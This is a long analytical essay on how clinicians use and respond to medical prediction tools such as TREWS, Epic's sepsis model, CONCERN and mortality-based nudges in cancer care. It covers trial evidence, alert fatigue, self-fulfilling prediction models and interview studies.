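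In 2022, Adams and colleagues compared septic patients whose TREWS alerts a clinician confirmed promptly with those whose alerts went longer without confirmation. The first group did better. This was a cohort study, as *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* correctly describes it, because nobody assigned patients to prompt or late confirmation. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, mistakenly calls it a trial and credits TREWS with lower sepsis mortality, shorter organ failure and earlier antibiotics.

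The difference matters because patients whose sepsis is easy to recognise may also be easier to save. In this invented example, 10% of patients with typical signs and 20% of those with unusual signs die, however quickly anyone confirms the alert.

| Signs of sepsis | Prompt confirmation | Deaths | Late or no confirmation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 400 patients | 40 | 100 patients | 10 |
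| Unusual | 200 patients | 40 | 300 patients | 60 |
| All | 600 patients | 80 (13.3%) | 400 patients | 70 (17.5%) |

Mortality is 4.2 percentage points lower with prompt confirmation, even though confirmation did not affect whether any patient died. The bias could also run the other way if doctors hurry to the patients who look closest to death. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity, but not for what a doctor saw at the bedside and didn't write down. A busy night shift could also bias the comparison by delaying both confirmation and other care.

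A hospital couldn't use even a perfect estimate of the benefit of prompt confirmation to work out what it would gain by installing TREWS, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. It needs to know how patients would do with its current arrangements, which may already include an alert. The community hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study of TREWS users, had previously used a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria.

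A randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand gives better evidence that sepsis alerts can change care. According to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of septic patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under usual care. The gap narrowed from about 8.3 percentage points at one hour to 5.5 points at three hours. The alerts therefore led to roughly one additional septic patient in 12 receiving antibiotics within the first hour, though some of these patients would have received them within three hours anyway.

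These percentages count only patients with sepsis. They would also improve if an alert made doctors quicker to give antibiotics to everyone with a fever, but that would harm the feverish patients who had nothing antibiotics could treat.

### Epic's sepsis model before and after staff could see it

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026), a preprint, measures antibiotic use among all inpatients in one natural experiment. On 21 August 2024, a health system made the scores from Epic's sepsis model visible to its clinicians. The researchers compared 86,884 hospital encounters from the 15 months before that date with 14,254 from the four months after it. They also trained models on the earlier patients to estimate what would have happened to the later ones if clinicians had not seen the scores.

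| Outcome | Expected without the scores | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 1.82% | 1.21% |
| Prolonged stay | 7.95% | 5.56% |
| Antibiotic use | 47.04% | 43.52% |
| Harm from overtreatment | 41.68% | 37.72% |

The researchers conclude that the results support the model's safety and effectiveness. If the scores caused all of these changes, they prevented about 87 of an expected 259 deaths in four months while reducing antibiotic use. That would be remarkable for software aimed at one condition, because the 259 includes deaths from every cause, such as stroke and cancer.

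Another possible explanation is that the two periods included different kinds of patients. The study includes about 195 encounters a day in the earlier period but only 111 a day in the later one. Hospitals rarely lose over 40% of their inpatients in a few months, so the later group may come from different wards or lack some records. For example, if the researchers extracted the data before the longest stays had ended, they would have left out many of the sickest patients. The later period also ran from late August to late December, so it missed most of the winter, when respiratory infections are common.

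Sepsis became less common after staff could see the scores. Early antibiotics may stop some infections from turning into sepsis, so the model could have contributed to this. But a healthier group of patients, or a change in how staff recorded diagnoses, would have the same effect. The estimates of what would have happened without the scores can account for recorded differences between patients, but not for other improvements the hospitals made in the same months. The study offers some reassurance that showing clinicians the scores didn't cause obvious harm, but it is weak evidence that the scores saved lives.

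### Turning nurses' concern into a message

Epic's model seemed accurate partly because doctors' orders reflect their suspicions. The CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses) early warning system predicts which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. It deliberately uses signs of clinicians' suspicions too, but takes them from nurses and shows them to the whole team.

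Worried nurses change how they measure a patient, according to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado medical campus where one of the developers works. The change starts before a nurse can say exactly what is wrong. She may check the patient's blood pressure every hour instead of the usual every four, check it at three in the morning, or add a comment beside a reading. If all the readings are normal, a score based on vital signs would stay low, but the number and timing of the readings still show that somebody is watching the patient closely.

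Staff rarely look at nurses' comments in the electronic record, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, which sets out the reasoning behind the CONCERN system. With paper charts, a nurse could circle a worrying value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front, but electronic records have no equally visible substitute. CONCERN combines machine learning with automatic analysis of nurses' notes to find the patterns that come before deterioration. Columbia University Irving Medical Center reports in *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system gives the care team an hourly risk score, based partly on how often and when nurses assess the patient.

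As with a doctor's test order, the score gives new information to colleagues, such as a doctor covering several wards at night, but not to the nurse whose worry it reflects. It can also rise for patients who are well, for instance when a new ward protocol requires readings every 15 minutes after an operation.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues published a cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. The trial was pragmatic, meaning that they studied the tool in routine care. In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as wards, to have the tool or go without it. This design suits a warning system because a doctor who sees scores for half the patients on her ward may well start watching the other half differently.

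The trial took place in two large American health systems. AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, reports that patients in the CONCERN group had a 35.6% lower risk of death, spent over half a day less in hospital on average, and had a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis. The number of deaths prevented by a given relative reduction depends on how many patients would otherwise die. A 35.6% reduction would prevent about seven deaths per 1,000 patients if 20 would otherwise die, and about 36 if 100 would.

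Because this trial was randomised, it provides much stronger evidence than the comparisons for TREWS and Epic's model. It also measured patient outcomes as well as whether staff looked at the score. But the reduction in deaths is so large that it needs confirming elsewhere. No warning could have prevented some of the deaths in hospital, so the benefit among the remaining patients would have to be even larger. Staff knew whether they had the tool, which may have affected how closely they watched patients. In a cluster trial, chance differences between wards also affect the result more than they would if the same number of patients were randomised individually.

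Hospital deaths and length of stay can also fall without anyone living longer. If a high score helps staff recognise that a patient is dying, they may talk to his family and arrange a hospice place sooner. That may be much better care, but the hospital's figures no longer include his death. Counting deaths within a fixed period, wherever they happen, avoids this problem. The developers also planned to measure unexpected transfers to intensive care, which are hard to interpret. A rise could mean that more patients deteriorated or that staff moved them in time.

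The trial tested the score together with its display and everything staff did in response, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from nurses' documentation. Researchers could find out by giving some wards a similar display based only on vital signs and laboratory results.

### Prompting a postponed conversation

Predictions can also help clinicians have conversations they already know they should have. Most people with cancer die without a recorded discussion of what they want from treatment. Oncologists correctly identify fewer than half of the patients who will die within six to 12 months, and a doctor who does recognise that a patient is dying may still put off the conversation until the next visit.

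Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested a way to prompt serious illness conversations among 78 clinicians and 14,607 patients at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics. An algorithm used the electronic record to estimate each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Every Thursday, clinicians received an email that compared their number of serious illness conversations with their colleagues' and linked to a list of up to six patients due the following week. These were the patients with the highest predicted risks, all at least 10%. On the morning of the visit, a text message reminded the clinician to consider the conversation, unless the clinician had opted out for that patient or someone had held one in the previous two months.

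The researchers used a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the intervention, starting at a randomly assigned time. All the clinics spent the first four weeks without it, and then two more of the eight clinic groups started it every four weeks. Staggering the start lets researchers separate the effect of the intervention from changes over time that affect all clinics alike.

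Clinicians documented a conversation in 3.6% of encounters with high-risk patients before the intervention and 15.2% after it. The adjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 8.2 to 15.5 in the paper's table (the upper limit is 12.5 in the text). About 85% of encounters with flagged patients still had no documented conversation after the intervention. Manz and colleagues suggest that clinicians lacked time, documented some conversations elsewhere, or disagreed with some flags because the algorithm had misclassified the patient.

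The intervention also affected patients whom the algorithm had not flagged. Their conversation rate rose from 0.8% to 2.8%, about a three-and-a-half-fold increase, compared with about fourfold for flagged patients. Because there were far more unflagged patients, they accounted for 328 of the 632 conversations held with the intervention in place. Clinicians may have got used to thinking about prognosis, as Manz and colleagues propose, or they may have responded to the emails, which counted conversations with any patient.

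It is therefore hard to say how much the prediction itself contributed. The clinics had received weekly emails comparing their performance for about a year before the trial, so those emails can't explain the whole increase. But no group received the same texts and lists with patients chosen by a simpler rule, such as having cancer that has spread. The trial shows that a prediction with a well-timed reminder changes what clinicians do, but not that they revised their estimates of patients' survival, since many may already have agreed with the algorithm.

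A later trial of similar nudges, *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, randomised clusters covering 4,450 high-risk patients. It compared nudges to clinicians, patients or both with an active control, which was a tougher test because the comparison group also received some intervention. Nudging both clinicians and patients led to only a marginal improvement. Part of the large effect in Pennsylvania may therefore reflect how little was happening before the nudges.

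Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the Pennsylvania clinics for 40 weeks, by which time the trial covered 20,506 patients. The effect lasted, with clinicians holding serious illness conversations in 13.5% of high-risk encounters with the intervention and 3.4% without it. Of the patients the algorithm flagged, 35.2% died during the study, compared with 3.4% of the others. But there were so many more unflagged patients that they accounted for 622 of the 1,417 deaths.

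Among patients who died, 7.5% of those in the intervention group and 10.4% of those in the control group had chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last two weeks. After adjustment for clinic and calendar period, the odds of such treatment were three-quarters lower with the intervention (odds ratio 0.25, confidence interval 0.11 to 0.57), and chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.70. Because most of the apparent effect comes from the adjustment, and only 24 patients in the control group had such treatment, the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

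The researchers found no significant difference in deaths in hospital, intensive care use near the end of life, hospice enrolment or time in a hospice. They did not measure patients' mood, distress or quality of life, where earlier studies had found benefits from such conversations, so it is unknown whether patients felt better as a result. The trial is strong evidence that clinicians' behaviour changed and modest evidence that treatment did.

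### Why staff stop responding to alerts

Manz's reminders paused for two months after a conversation and listed at most six patients a week for each clinician. Many sepsis alerts have no such limits, and staff who receive too many gradually stop paying attention, which researchers call alert fatigue. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, an article for nurse leaders, describes nurses tiring of sepsis alerts that interrupt them about patients who clearly aren't at risk.

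False alarms are only part of the problem, because a correct sepsis alert doesn't help a nurse who has already started the patient on antibiotics. Kamran and colleagues' figures from Michigan records imply that about 18,600 patients reached the alert threshold at some point in their stay. About 3,000 of them had sepsis, but only about 750 of those reached the threshold before staff had ordered any test or treatment for it. Roughly one in 25 flagged patients therefore had sepsis that staff had not yet begun to investigate or treat.

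Under these conditions, experience teaches even a diligent nurse who has nothing against computers to dismiss alerts. About 24 times in 25, ignoring an alert does no harm, because the patient either doesn't have sepsis or is already being treated for it. In the remaining case, she may never learn that an earlier response would have helped.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as much as to the model. The much higher figure for TREWS, 89%, doesn't measure quite the same thing. A nurse may read an alert and check the patient without clicking the button that acknowledges it. The commentary points out that the systems also differed in their training data, the condition they predicted and the support their hospitals gave them.

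A low response rate isn't proof of alert fatigue, because staff are right to ignore an alert that is nearly worthless. Ignoring alerts becomes harmful when staff carry the habit over to alerts that deserve attention, including those from a better model that look the same on the screen. A hospital could check for this by following the same staff over several months and recording how often they respond to alerts that later prove useful. If that rate falls along with the response rate for useless alerts, staff have stopped telling the two apart.

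Hospitals could silence the alert once somebody has ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. This would remove many of the alerts that lead staff to start ignoring them, but the next shift would get no warning, and neither would a doctor who ordered a culture only as a precaution. A score that anyone can look up, with an interrupting alert only when nobody has acted, seems a better compromise. The studies of TREWS and CONCERN did not compare these designs directly.

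### When a prediction changes the data that judge it

When staff act on a prediction, they change patients' outcomes, which the hospital later uses to judge the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients and still rank them by risk as well as before, or better.

Their example concerns people with advanced cancer who receive radiotherapy to relieve symptoms. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to give it only to patients likely to live long enough to benefit. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment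 from the patients it was helping.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and used to give everyone radiotherapy. Radiotherapy has no effect on survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but it raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for those with fast-growing ones. The hospital now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

| Tumour | Patients | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone was treated | Survivors under the new policy |
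|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 500 | 60% | 300 | 300 |
| Fast-growing | 500 | 40% | 200 | 100 |
| All | 1,000 | | 500 | 400 |

Under the new policy, 100 fewer patients survive to six months, but the AUROC rises. Under the old policy, the 500 survivors and 500 deaths formed 250,000 pairs. The survivor had the higher predicted survival in 90,000 of these pairs, and the predictions were tied in 120,000, so the AUROC was (90,000 + 60,000) / 250,000, or 0.60. Under the new policy there are 400 survivors and 600 deaths, and the same calculation gives 170,000 / 240,000, or 0.71. The two groups now differ more in survival because the policy lowered survival in the group that already fared worse.

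A manager who looked only at AUROC would conclude that the model was working better than expected. One who also checked calibration would see a problem, because the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survive. But if the hospital treats this as ordinary drift and refits the model to recent data, the new version will predict 20%. It will be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71, and the policy will continue to harm the same patients.

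Good models can fail the same checks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack, the other 800 have a 5% risk, and nobody receives preventive treatment. If a hospital uses the model to find the 200 high-risk patients and gives them a drug that cuts their risk to 10%, heart attacks fall from 100 to 60. The AUROC also falls, from 0.72 to 0.57, because the treated patients' risk is now closer to everyone else's. If the hospital then withdrew the model for poor accuracy and those patients went untreated, heart attacks would rise back to 100.

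van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that success of this kind could explain some low AUROCs after a model goes live, including the one that Wong and colleagues found for Epic's sepsis model. It is possible, but there's little sign of it in that case, because the model flagged few septic patients before doctors at Michigan had acted.

The proofs cover a deliberately simple situation in which patients fall into two groups, the hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and clinicians now follow the threshold exactly. In simulations under these assumptions, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared even when the treatment helped patients on average and didn't work very differently in the two groups. Real clinicians will make exceptions, which weakens the self-fulfilling effect. For example, an oncologist who knows that fast-growing tumours respond well to radiotherapy would be right to overrule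 the policy, because the survival model doesn't include that information about treatment.

The paper also proves that, in this setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not improved treatment decisions. If the observed risk in each group stayed the same, either treatment didn't change or the change made no difference to the outcome. The reasoning is sound, but it applies only to the outcome that the model predicts. Manz's algorithm predicted death to prompt a conversation that nobody expected to prevent the death. Such a model can stay well calibrated and still be useful.

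Manz's results don't show whether high predicted risks led oncologists to stop treatment that would have kept patients alive, because the researchers measured late chemotherapy only among patients who died. Such a death would have counted as a correct prediction, and the missing chemotherapy as an improvement in care. Nothing in the results suggests that this happened, but checking would require comparing survival among all the flagged patients, including those who lived.

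Process variables can create a faster feedback loop. A high CONCERN score may lead a nurse to check a patient more often, and if the model uses the extra checks as a sign of concern, the next hourly score will rise even if the patient is no sicker. A sepsis alert could prompt a blood culture order that raises the sepsis score. A doctor might take the rise as new evidence, although it is partly a result of the model's earlier output. If developers then retrained the model on these records, it would learn to associate frequent checks with less danger than before, because some checks were prompted by an alert rather than by a nurse's own concern.

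van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials in which some clinicians have access to the model and others don't. Comparing average outcomes between the two groups would expose the harm in the radiotherapy example, which accuracy checks would miss. Simply comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is easier but risks the problems seen in the study of Epic's model. They also recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. For the patients in the table, such a model would give 60% survival with or without radiotherapy for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with it and 20% without it for fast-growing ones, which makes the right choice obvious. But the hospital's old records couldn't supply the figures for untreated patients, because it had treated everyone.

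## What clinicians say in interviews and surveys

Researchers can ask clinicians what a prediction added to their own view of the patient, either soon after an alert or in a longer interview. Alert response rates and death rates can't show this. Clinicians' answers are the most direct evidence of what they already knew, but weaker evidence of how the prediction affected their decisions, because they may not notice a small influence or may misremember their earlier opinions.

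### Answers within hours of a sepsis alert

In *Clinician Perception of a Machine Learning-Based Early Warning System*, Ginestra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) surveyed staff at a Philadelphia teaching hospital about 362 sepsis alerts over six weeks in late 2016. The hospital had been using the alert for five months. Within six hours of each alert, the researchers sought answers from the patient's nurse and a provider (a doctor or an advanced practice provider). They received 180 answers from nurses and 107 from providers.

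| Answer after the alert | Nurses | Providers |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the patient had sepsis | 13% | 40% |
| Identified a new clinical finding | 24% | 13% |
| Did not change their view of the sepsis risk | 55% | 62% |
| Changed the patient's care | 30% | 9% |
| Found the alert helpful | 42% | 16% |

Up to 38% of providers may have changed their view of the risk, about three times as many as identified a new finding. Changing a view without a new finding is reasonable, because a prediction can improve how a clinician weighs facts she already has. The published summary doesn't show whether providers raised or lowered their estimates of the risk, or whether their new views were more accurate.

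Providers probably found the alert less helpful partly because they more often suspected sepsis already. A nurse can also respond to an alert by checking the patient more often, while a provider may count only a new test or drug as a change in care. A conference abstract on the same survey, *Clinician perception of the effectiveness of an automated early warning system*, fits this explanation. Staff who liked the alert mentioned closer monitoring and better team communication, while staff who did not like it complained of irrelevant findings and abnormalities they already knew about.

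The abstract, which covers 247 alerts, also reports that the share of providers who found the alert helpful rose from 13% to 33% after 48 hours. The abstract suggests that providers came to agree with the prediction as the illness developed. But only 30 of the 83 providers answered the second survey. The share who thought the patient had sepsis also fell from 67% to 40%, which is evidence against that explanation.

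Hospital records allow a rough check on these answers. *A Machine Learning Algorithm to Predict Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (Giannini, Ginestra and colleagues, 2019), by many of the same researchers, compared 1,540 patients whom the software flagged while it ran silently with 2,137 flagged after staff began to receive alerts. With the alerts, staff ordered slightly more lactate tests and gave slightly more intravenous fluid, but they did not order significantly more blood cultures or start antibiotics more often. This agrees with the providers' reports that the alert seldom changed what they did.

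The records are less clear about whether staff already suspected sepsis. Only 27% of flagged patients had active orders for at least two of broad-spectrum antibiotics, blood cultures and lactate in the 12 hours before the alert. A provider may suspect sepsis without ordering two of these. But the 40% who thought the patient had sepsis answered after receiving the alert, so some may have thought so because of it.

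Giannini and colleagues also found some evidence that the alert mattered most when staff did not already suspect the condition. Among patients without those earlier orders, the median time to intensive care transfer fell from 24 hours to 8. It did not change significantly among patients whom staff already suspected of having the condition. This was a before-and-after comparison, and deaths did not fall in either group.

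Providers answered the survey for only 107 of the 362 alerts, and about 14 of them reported a new finding. Because the other 255 alerts got no response, the true share of alerts with a new finding could be anywhere between 4% and 74%. Neither extreme is likely, but the responses may undercount new findings, since a provider who had just discovered that a patient was septic may well have been too busy to fill in a questionnaire.

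### Why familiar inputs help and hurt

The 20 doctors and nurses interviewed for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* were much more positive about TREWS, which they had used for at least six months. All of them preferred it to the hospital's previous alert. One physician called the old alert irritating because it kept prompting staff to reorder lactate, even after they had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis.

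Most interviewees couldn't explain how TREWS differed from the old system, and some wrongly believed that it also checked measurements against fixed limits. They didn't think understanding the logic behind a particular alert would change their decisions. They trusted TREWS because they had watched it work on different patients, colleagues had recommended it, and studies had tested it.

Clinicians also valued being able to confirm an alert by looking at the patient. After clinicians gave feedback, the developers made TREWS send an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which the researchers think probably helped staff accept it. But the delay also gives staff more time to recognise sepsis themselves before the alert arrives. In the Michigan records that Kamran and colleagues studied, staff had usually ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

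Clinicians often find a prediction more believable when they can check it against facts they know, but those facts also make the prediction seem redundant. An earlier alert could be more informative, but they would have less reason to believe it. When researchers asked TREWS users what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, some wanted evidence from a clinical trial. Others said they would need to dismiss an alert and later see the patient diagnosed with sepsis. The trial would be much better evidence, because even a doctor who correctly judges that each of 20 patients has a 5% risk, and dismisses all 20 alerts, should expect one of the patients to develop sepsis.

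The conflict also came up in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), a study of 24 intensive-care clinicians who received treatment advice from an AI. Eight expected the AI to follow existing guidelines. One participant suggested that a clinician might be convinced by evidence that the AI matched 95% of her own past decisions, because it could then run overnight without waking her. That could save a lot of work, but an AI trained to copy her could improve on her judgement only by being more consistent.

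A prediction based on data already in the patient's record can still be useful, because the clinician may not have considered all of that data. TREWS users described the system as a "second pair of eyes" when they had too much information to follow. For example, a nurse with six patients may have recorded a slightly raised temperature, a faster pulse and a small fall in blood pressure without connecting them. An alert based on those three readings gives her new information, so she isn't double counting them if she takes it seriously. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a review of professionals' views, similarly found that they valued predictions when the data were diffuse and outcomes were hard to foresee. By contrast, physicians in the review *Barriers to and Facilitators of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Health Care* said they would be less likely to use an AI because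 they already knew the patient's condition.

### Using a score to form and check a hypothesis

In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane. Both hospitals used Q-ADDS, which converts a patient's latest vital signs into a score from 0 to 8 or more. At higher scores, staff must take set actions, up to calling the emergency team. The larger hospital had about 150,000 alerts a year for 116,000 admissions.

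Clinicians considered the score most useful for deciding which patients to see first. They also found it very useful for checking possible explanations after examining a patient. One nurse manager described seeing a high score and a fast pulse, considering a blood clot in the lung, and working through the possibilities. A junior doctor said that a tool showing a reasonable chance of sepsis could persuade them to order blood cultures for a patient with a slight fever and a fast pulse. In both examples, the score affects how worried clinicians are, but they still have to find the cause.

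Interviewees also valued the score for confirming their intuition, which can easily lead to double counting. Suppose a nurse is worried because her patient is breathing fast and has a pulse of 130. A high score based on those same two readings confirms that the hospital's formula also rates them as serious, but it isn't a third sign of illness. Junior staff said the score helped them ask a senior colleague for help, which is a good use of it. But a senior doctor who hears "I'm worried, and the score is 7" may count two reasons for concern when there is only one. Doctors in the study said they gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to the score. That makes sense, because she may also have noticed things the vital signs leave out, such as how the patient looks.

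An alert that names a diagnosis can also lead clinicians to focus on it too early. A nurse educator had seen colleagues become fixated on sepsis when the patient had an unrelated problem. Blythe and colleagues therefore recommend that developers avoid suggesting diagnoses before a clinician has examined the patient. The recommendation seems sensible, but the interviews can't show that it would reduce errors.

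Some alerts were redundant because staff knew what was normal for the patient. One junior doctor described nurses having to call at night because a patient whose systolic blood pressure was usually 95 had dropped to 89, just below the alert threshold of 90. Another wanted to change the limits for a reading that wasn't a concern and see the new score. This would be a practical way to use private information, since the new score would show whether the other readings were still worrying. But three doctors warned against changing the criteria for emergency calls just because a patient's alerts were repetitive, since such patients still need frequent observation.

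Interviews like these show the range of opinions better than they show how common each one is. Even if the 15 clinicians had been chosen at random, the interviews would have had about a one in five chance of missing an opinion held by a tenth of the staff.

### Advice that contradicts the clinician

Physicians who used TREWS said they relied on their own judgement when they disagreed with the system. They said an alert might make them think of another diagnosis but did not sway them. If clinicians really ignored all advice that contradicted them, predictions could make them more confident but could never correct a mistaken decision.

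The study by Sivaraman and colleagues is a good test of this claim because the researchers chose cases in which the AI disagreed with common practice. The AI recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for patients with sepsis. Each clinician judged four real cases while thinking aloud, the first without the AI and the other three with it. The researchers used the transcripts to sort the clinicians by how they had responded.

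| Response to the AI | Clinicians | Decisions with AI | Decisions it did not affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | 7 | 21 | 21 |
| Negotiated, accepting some parts | 12 | 36 | 18 |
| Accepted or rejected it as a whole | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Always accepted at least part | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 24 | 72 | 45 |

By this count, the advice influenced 27 of 72 decisions (38%). One clinician who negotiated agreed that a vasopressor might be needed but would have given fluid first and waited a couple of hours to see if it worked. Others accepted the AI's advice when they were unsure, including one who called the choice a coin toss. Deferring when unsure is sensible if clinicians are right more often when they feel confident, but the researchers couldn't check this because nobody knew the best treatment.

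The clinicians' recorded choices show a smaller effect. They chose the same direction of treatment as the AI in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't. They made only 24 decisions without the AI, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The agreement rate also misses some of the AI's influence. A clinician who accepts a vasopressor but delays it counts as disagreeing. So does one who keeps her plan but becomes less sure of it, as some who ignored the advice did.

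The experiment with GPs and a cancer calculator only partly supports the claim that clinicians ignore contradictory advice. The GPs often kept their original estimates and rarely changed their referral decisions, but they moved further towards the calculator's figure when it was further from their own. Clinicians who say they ignore contradictory advice may therefore be describing their decisions accurately while overlooking changes in their estimates. For example, a GP might lower her estimate but still refer the patient.

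Clinicians on a ward may also have better reasons to disagree than the GPs did, because they can examine the patient. Eleven of Sivaraman's participants said they would want more information from the bedside. Some would raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to find out whether more fluid was likely to help. A clinician who responds to a disagreement by doing such a test is still considering the advice, even if she then rejects it. The participants had only the recorded data, so the study can't show how often an examination would have proved them right.

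All 24 clinicians worked for one academic hospital system. Seven ignored the AI, but even if the 24 had been a random sample, the share of similar clinicians who would ignore it could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

### Autonomy and over-reliance

For *An Evaluation of Clinician and Informatician Perspectives on Medication Harm Risk Prediction Tools* (2026), Lam, Barras and colleagues interviewed 11 pharmacists, six doctors and five informaticians (specialists in health data systems) at three hospitals in Queensland. The interviews used the example of AIME-Frail, which ranks patients by their risk of harm from medicines, using facts such as frailty, length of stay and high-risk drugs. Pharmacists would learn these facts anyway when reviewing a patient's medicines, but the ranking can help them decide which patients to review first.

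Participants wanted such tools to support their judgement and wanted to be able to override the scores. They saw frequent overrides as a sign that a tool did not suit clinical practice. That may be true, but frequent overrides can also mean that clinicians are rejecting good predictions too often. To tell which had happened, a hospital would need to compare patients' later outcomes with both the scores and the overrides.

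Participants in Lam and colleagues' study worried that relying on a tool would weaken critical thinking, but they wanted standard actions for each level of risk and cited Q-ADDS as a good example. The nurses in Blythe's study, who used Q-ADDS every day, were much less happy with it. Experienced nurses said that fixed responses discouraged staff from asking why a patient was getting worse. Some had seen colleagues fail to act on their own concerns because the score was below the threshold. Lam and colleagues interviewed no nurses, which may partly explain the difference, since a protocol can look more attractive to people who don't have to follow it many times a day.

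The participants in Lam's study had only heard a description of AIME-Frail, and several said it was hard to comment on a tool they hadn't seen. They had also volunteered, so they may have been unusually interested in such tools. They said clinicians would generally adopt a tool that showed clear benefits. But Lam and colleagues report that in their earlier evaluation of AIME-Frail, pharmacists' limited use of it reduced its effect. Interview answers about adopting a tool are therefore weak evidence of whether clinicians will use it.

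Interviews are an especially poor way to measure over-reliance. Several TREWS users feared that clinicians would stop assessing patients for themselves, and one had seen it happen, but they were talking about other people. A clinician who follows a wrong prediction usually believes it is right, so she can't report the mistake until she learns the outcome. She may also be sincere but wrong when she says she doesn't trust the system too much. In Jacobs's experiment with antidepressants, clinicians were about as confident when the advice was incorrect as when it was correct.

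### Predictions of death in cancer care

*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)* reports interviews with 19 oncology physicians, advanced practice providers, nurses and social workers. ALERT predicts whether a patient with an advanced solid cancer will die within six months, and is meant to prompt a serious illness conversation. The clinicians thought an objective prediction could ease their distress when planning end-of-life care. They also expected it to lead to earlier conversations and palliative care referrals, limit aggressive procedures, and give patients time to put their affairs in order.

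A prediction that only confirmed what these clinicians already believed could still be useful, because it could prompt a conversation they had been putting off. Manz and colleagues also mention that some clinicians consider these conversations appropriate only close to death. A six-month prediction could help with both obstacles without adding any new fact about the patient.

The trial by Manz and colleagues, which used a different algorithm, supports the expectation that conversations would increase but gives only modest evidence that care near the end of life became less aggressive. It did not measure whether the predictions eased clinicians' distress.

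The ALERT interviewees also found it difficult to combine predictions with their own expertise, and they worried that new treatments would make the model less accurate. If a patient is about to start a drug that did not exist when the model was built, the oncologist has good reason to expect longer survival than the model predicts. She has less reason to adjust the prediction for the patient's age or the spread of the cancer if the model already uses them.
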